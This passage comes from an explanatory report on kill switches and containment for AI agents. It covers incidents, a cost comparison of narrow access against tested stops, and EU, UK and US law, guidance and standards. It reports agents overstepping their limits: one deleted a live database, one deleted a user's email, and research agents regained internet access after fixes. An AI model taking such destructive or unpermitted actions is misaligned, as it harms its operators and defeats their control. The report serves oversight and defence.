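| Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | A destructive effect that preceded any warning | No access to the live database |
| Yue's email agent, February 2026 | The control | An enforced stop that she could use from her phone |
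| Attackers' coding agents, September 2025 | The targets' lack of authority over the agents | Earlier detection by the developer |

Four cases can't show which limit is most common. People publish incidents that are dramatic or embarrassing, and the Replit and email cases each rest largely on one person's account. The public bug reports about agent frameworks discussed earlier add examples of controls failing, but they have the same bias.

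### Whether prevention would have helped more

One reading of these incidents is that companies should spend on configuration and narrow access before they buy a kill switch. Replit's agent was able to delete a live database because it had access to it. Yue's agent needed permission to read her email and make suggestions, but it also had permission to delete email. OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same credential for a shared service, and the agents came into contact through that service. In each case, removing the extra access would not have made the agents much worse at their intended tasks.

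Prevention also doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. A kill switch does nothing until a person or a rule triggers it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff decided that they didn't need to stop anything. Members of Congress proposed a kill-switch law within days of the company's disclosure, but the problem in June was that staff didn't decide to stop.

The reply is that prevention fails, and the same incident is the best evidence of this. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restricted the requests that agents could make, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI now advises companies never to assume that a single control is fully robust, and to use several independent controls for prevention, detection and limiting damage. It also warns that gaps appear over time as people make small changes that seem unrelated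 to security.

Narrow access also can't prevent all harm, because an agent that pays suppliers needs access to payments. The company can cap the amounts and restrict the accounts, but a hijacked agent can still do harm within those limits until the company stops it.

Suppose the accounts-payable agents would go wrong ten times a year and cost $50,000 each time. If narrower access prevented eight of those cases and a tested stop cut the loss in each of the other two by 80%, the annual loss would fall from $500,000 to $20,000.

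| Protection | Cases a year | Loss per case | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Narrow access | 2 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Tested stop | 10 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Both | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The last row is optimistic because the two cases that get past the narrower permissions may involve a skilled attacker, who is also more likely to defeat the stop. The table also assumes the damage builds up gradually. If the full $50,000 in each case goes out in one payment before anyone notices, the stop saves nothing and the yearly loss with both protections is still $100,000.

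Narrow access should therefore come first wherever one tool call can do most of the damage, such as deleting a database or making a large payment. A stop is worthwhile when harm accumulates over many calls, such as a run of small fraudulent payments or an agent emptying an inbox message by message. The accounts-payable agents can do both kinds of damage, so their operator needs a limit on the size of each payment and a tested stop.

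## What laws and official guidance require

As of December 2026, none of the AI laws, bills, guidance and standards described below requires the operator of an accounts-payable agent to measure how quickly it can stop that agent. The EU's AI Act has the most explicit stop requirement, but that requirement doesn't apply yet and probably won't cover an agent that only pays invoices. Most of the US proposals concern companies that develop or sell models. The cyber agencies' guidance is closer to what an operator needs, but it is voluntary. European rules on algorithmic trading, however, already require investment firms to test their kill function.

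### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider is the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

The Act sets no time limit and doesn't explain what a safe state is for an agent. For an agent that makes payments, a sensible reading is that every payment is complete or cancelled and nothing is queued. Killing the host process halfway through a batch wouldn't achieve that.

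The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation that covers human oversight, and to test each system before release against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The time a system takes to halt could be one of those metrics, but the Act doesn't require it. For most high-risk uses the provider assesses its own compliance, so it's possible that nobody outside the company ever sees the stop function work.

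Article 26 applies to the deployer, the company that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. The duty to suspend use implies that the deployer must be able to stop the system, but it could probably satisfy an inspector with training records, logs and a named person in charge. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use has the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

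An agent is high-risk if it does certain kinds of work, however much autonomy it has. The list includes screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and running safety functions in critical infrastructure. Systems on the list are exempt if they do only narrow or preparatory tasks and don't profile people. Safety components in regulated products, such as lifts, are also high-risk.

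Paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Articles 14 and 26 don't cover an agent that does this, even if it could empty the company's bank account. They do cover an agent that ranks job applicants, because the Act is meant to protect people's safety and rights, and a company can look after its own money. The classification can change with the task, so the main agent might become high-risk if it started checking the creditworthiness of suppliers who are sole traders.

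Neither article applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Most systems already in service on those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

Article 55, which already applies, separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, protect the model and report serious incidents. It doesn't mention a kill switch, as TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* points out.

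### Guidance from the Five Eyes agencies

Cyber agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) jointly produced the guidance that CISA released on 1 May 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) says the guidance is for large organisations, infrastructure operators and government. It is not legally binding.

The agencies recommend that designers make it possible to monitor and interrupt agents during a task. They advise vendors and operators to set agents to stop and call a person when a situation is uncertain, and to develop and test procedures for containing a compromised agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends setting rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and storing logs where agents can't write to them.

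An auditor could fairly ask an operator for the records of its last incident test. But the guidance sets no time limit for halting an agent and no pass mark, and it doesn't require the test to stop a running agent, so a company could hold a tabletop discussion and claim to have tested its procedures.

The larger problem for the accounts-payable company is that the agencies advise against running its agent in its present form. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and have a person approve high-impact actions beforehand. They describe a similar case, in which a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one of the agent's minor tools and uses that access to approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent did everything under its own name, so the attack takes longer to detect.

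To follow the guidance, the company would need a person to approve each significant payment. Some companies will decide that this defeats the purpose of having the agent. Those companies will depend more on being able to stop the agent, and they can't cite the guidance to support how they work.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in a shorter summary that if a company can't "understand, monitor or contain" an agent's actions, the agent isn't ready for deployment, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

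### The NCSC's interim advice

On 20 August, after several incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions, the NCSC published further advice in a blog post. According to ICAEW, the advice is for designers and operators in organisations of any size that build environments for agents. It too is voluntary.

The advice on stopping an agent is more specific than in the May guidance. An operator should always be able to "pull the plug" on it immediately once someone detects or reports an incident. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, explains that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and that the operator may also need to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model.

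These are two of the six cut-off points described earlier, and neither stops a payment already in the bank's queue. A company that runs the model on its own servers also has to find and cut the internal connection between the agent and the model, because disconnecting from the internet leaves that connection in place.

The word "immediately" sets no time limit, so the accounts-payable company could follow the advice in good faith with a halt time of ten seconds or two minutes. It would have to choose its own limit and record a test result, as described in the section on shutdown tests.

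Two other recommendations affect how quickly someone gives the stop command. The NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are watching, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx, quoted by Professional Security, says that a company that doesn't know "who pulls the plug at 2am" is running an experiment in production. The NCSC also recommends making an agent's activity outside the company easy to trace to its operator, for example by adding identifying information to its messages, so that a supplier who receives a strange email knows whom to call.

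The NCSC is working on formal guidance to replace the blog post, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It doesn't appear to have published it by early December 2026, so the August advice is still current.

### Proposals in the United States

Congress has three bills on stopping AI systems or agents, and California's governor has issued an executive order. None of the bills appears to have passed either chamber by 1 December 2026.

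| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Stopping ability | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that offer very large AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them | Stop the model, cut off users or accounts, shut the system down | Confirmation that an order was carried out, then a government check | In a House committee on 26 November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies that sell advanced models in the US | A kill switch that the company itself would operate | No test in published accounts of the bill | Fast-track attempt failed in the Senate on 16 September; House bill introduced on 24 September |
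| Stop Rogue AI Act | The standards agency NIST, which would write standards for organisations with agents on their networks | Finding an agent and cutting off its access | Would depend on what NIST wrote | Introduced in the House on 15 September |
| California executive order | No company directly; experts are to make recommendations | Emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models | Independent checks of the shutoffs, if the state adopts the idea | Issued |

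The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed text. It covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Department of Homeland Security would write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop these systems, and could order them to act after a serious incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would carry out the order, so officials could not stop a system directly.

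A company that received an order would have to obey "as soon as practicable", preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance, for instance through an inspection. Appealing wouldn't suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an order. The bill provides for evidence of compliance only after an emergency. It doesn't set a time limit for halting a model or require a drill, although the department's rules might.

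The accounts-payable company wouldn't be covered, because it doesn't offer the model to anyone else. A large software vendor that earned enough from agents built on another firm's model might have duties of its own, because the definition includes companies that operate "a system that incorporates such technology".

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. A covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced the bill with Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, after which it would have to be reintroduced.

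Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let the developer decide whether to press the button. Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can prevent. Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He also asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for prescription analysis. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, and Kennedy replied that more study would cause more delay. The Senate never voted on the merits. Paul's concern is reasonable for a broadly worded bill, and the thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act are one way to address it.

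The Stop Rogue AI Act is the only one of the three aimed at organisations with agents in their own systems. Its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, say companies often can't tell how many unauthorised agents they have or who built them. Gottheimer wants organisations to be able to cut off an agent's access "the second something looks wrong" (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*). NIST's standards are normally voluntary for private companies, so the bill might produce useful instructions without requiring anyone to follow them.

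The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill, also treats the two groups differently. It would require developers of the largest models to publish plans for severe risks and accept outside review, while companies that only use other firms' tools would have the lightest duties (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill, as introduced, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". In November, one of the bill's two authors was rewriting it without the other's agreement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

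California's order has less legal force than any of these bills would have, but it addresses whether emergency shutoffs work, which most of the bills do not. According to Gulf News, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts for recommendations that include independent checks of these shutoffs. If the state acts on this, developers might have to show that their shutoffs work before an emergency.

### The amendment that the UK government rejected

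In the UK, Lord Clement-Jones proposed a kill-switch amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government rejected it, arguing that Britain can't simply turn AI off and that blocking access to models at home wouldn't stop people from building or misusing them abroad.

The main argument for such a power is that a government working out its legal powers during a crisis will lose hours or days. Lieu makes this argument for his own bill, writing that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The government's second objection does not defeat it, because a switch that works only in Britain could still protect British hospitals or banks from a faulty service that they all use.

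The first objection is harder to answer. In the TechRadar article, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot sides with the government because large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services, and shutting them all down would do more damage than one faulty agent. He recommends being able to revoke one agent's credentials without disturbing anything else. That is good advice for a company, but a government may still need a wider power for other kinds of emergency.

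### Voluntary standards and certificates

A company can adopt a standard without waiting for a law, and its customers or insurers may insist that it does. Three standards are relevant, but none sets a maximum halt time or requires a count of late effects.

| Standard | What it requires on stopping | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Ways to override, disengage or deactivate a system that isn't performing as intended, with clear responsibilities | The company's own documents; NIST issues no certificate |
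| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Controls for operating and monitoring AI systems, without one devoted to a kill switch | An outside audit of how the company manages AI |
| AIUC-1 (2025) | Ways for people to intervene while an agent is working, and plans for failures | An outside audit and repeated technical tests |

NIST's framework comes closest to describing the ability to shut down an AI agent. It also lists response times to failures among the safety metrics a company should track, but doesn't specify which responses to time or how fast they should be. A company could cite a written procedure as evidence of a deactivation mechanism even if nobody had ever used the procedure.

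ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard. A certificate shows that a company identifies its AI risks, chooses controls and reviews them. If the accounts-payable company has listed a shutdown test among its controls, the auditor can check that the test took place, but the company might still get the certificate without listing one.

AIUC-1 is a standard specifically for AI agents, from a company that arranges insurance for them. It requires outside technical testing at least every three months, which suits software that changes often. The tests focus on problems such as harmful answers and unsafe tool calls, so an agent could do well on them and still make payments after its kill switch is used. The standard changes regularly, so a buyer should read the version named on the certificate.

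CREST, a non-profit body for security testers, has launched an accreditation for firms that test AI systems. The accreditation can help a company choose a competent tester, but the company still has to ask that tester to stop an agent mid-task and watch the payment system. The company can also require this in a vendor contract that sets a halt time, rules out late effects, and calls for a new test after each material change.

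### When a developer has to shut down a model

If a law required developers to keep a kill switch, companies that had done nothing wrong would lose a service they relied on if the switch were ever used. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that a switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too readily or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer more, because many of them depend on the same few models.

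The suspension of Fable 5 in June showed that existing powers allow a model to be withdrawn. The AI Kill Switch Act would reduce the danger to users somewhat by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and a graduated approach, such as slowing a model down or moving customers to an earlier version. Developers would have to notify users of an order "to the extent practicable", so the notice could come after the model was withdrawn.

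A shutdown might also miss some copies of the model. A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but Gulf News notes that its control doesn't automatically extend to versions other people run. An accounts-payable agent that used a downloaded model on the company's own servers would keep running.

Guccione hopes mandatory switches would let customers rely on controls they can verify instead of vendors' assurances. The bill as written would give them little information for doing so, because it exempts non-public information in developers' submissions from disclosure under freedom-of-information law. A customer might know that the government had checked a shutdown without learning what it found.

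Companies that depend on the model are responsible for the planning. Guccione advises them to list the business processes that use AI and, for each one, the provider and the connected data and systems. They can then decide which processes need a fallback. For example, if agents handle 300 accounts payable invoices each working day and three clerks can each process 40 by hand, the clerks could process only 120 of the 300 without the agents.

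- Invoices left over each day: 300 − (3 × 40) = 180
- Backlog after ten working days: 180 × 10 = 1,800

Fable 5 was unavailable for roughly ten working days. The backlog is manageable if no more than 120 invoices a day are urgent and the clerks know which ones. They therefore need a list of due dates they can open without the agent.

Barlet recommends having a second model available. The company should run its shutdown tests with that model too, and require a person to approve any switch to it. When calls to the first model fail, the framework can't detect whether the developer has withdrawn the model or the company's own security team has blocked it to stop the agent.
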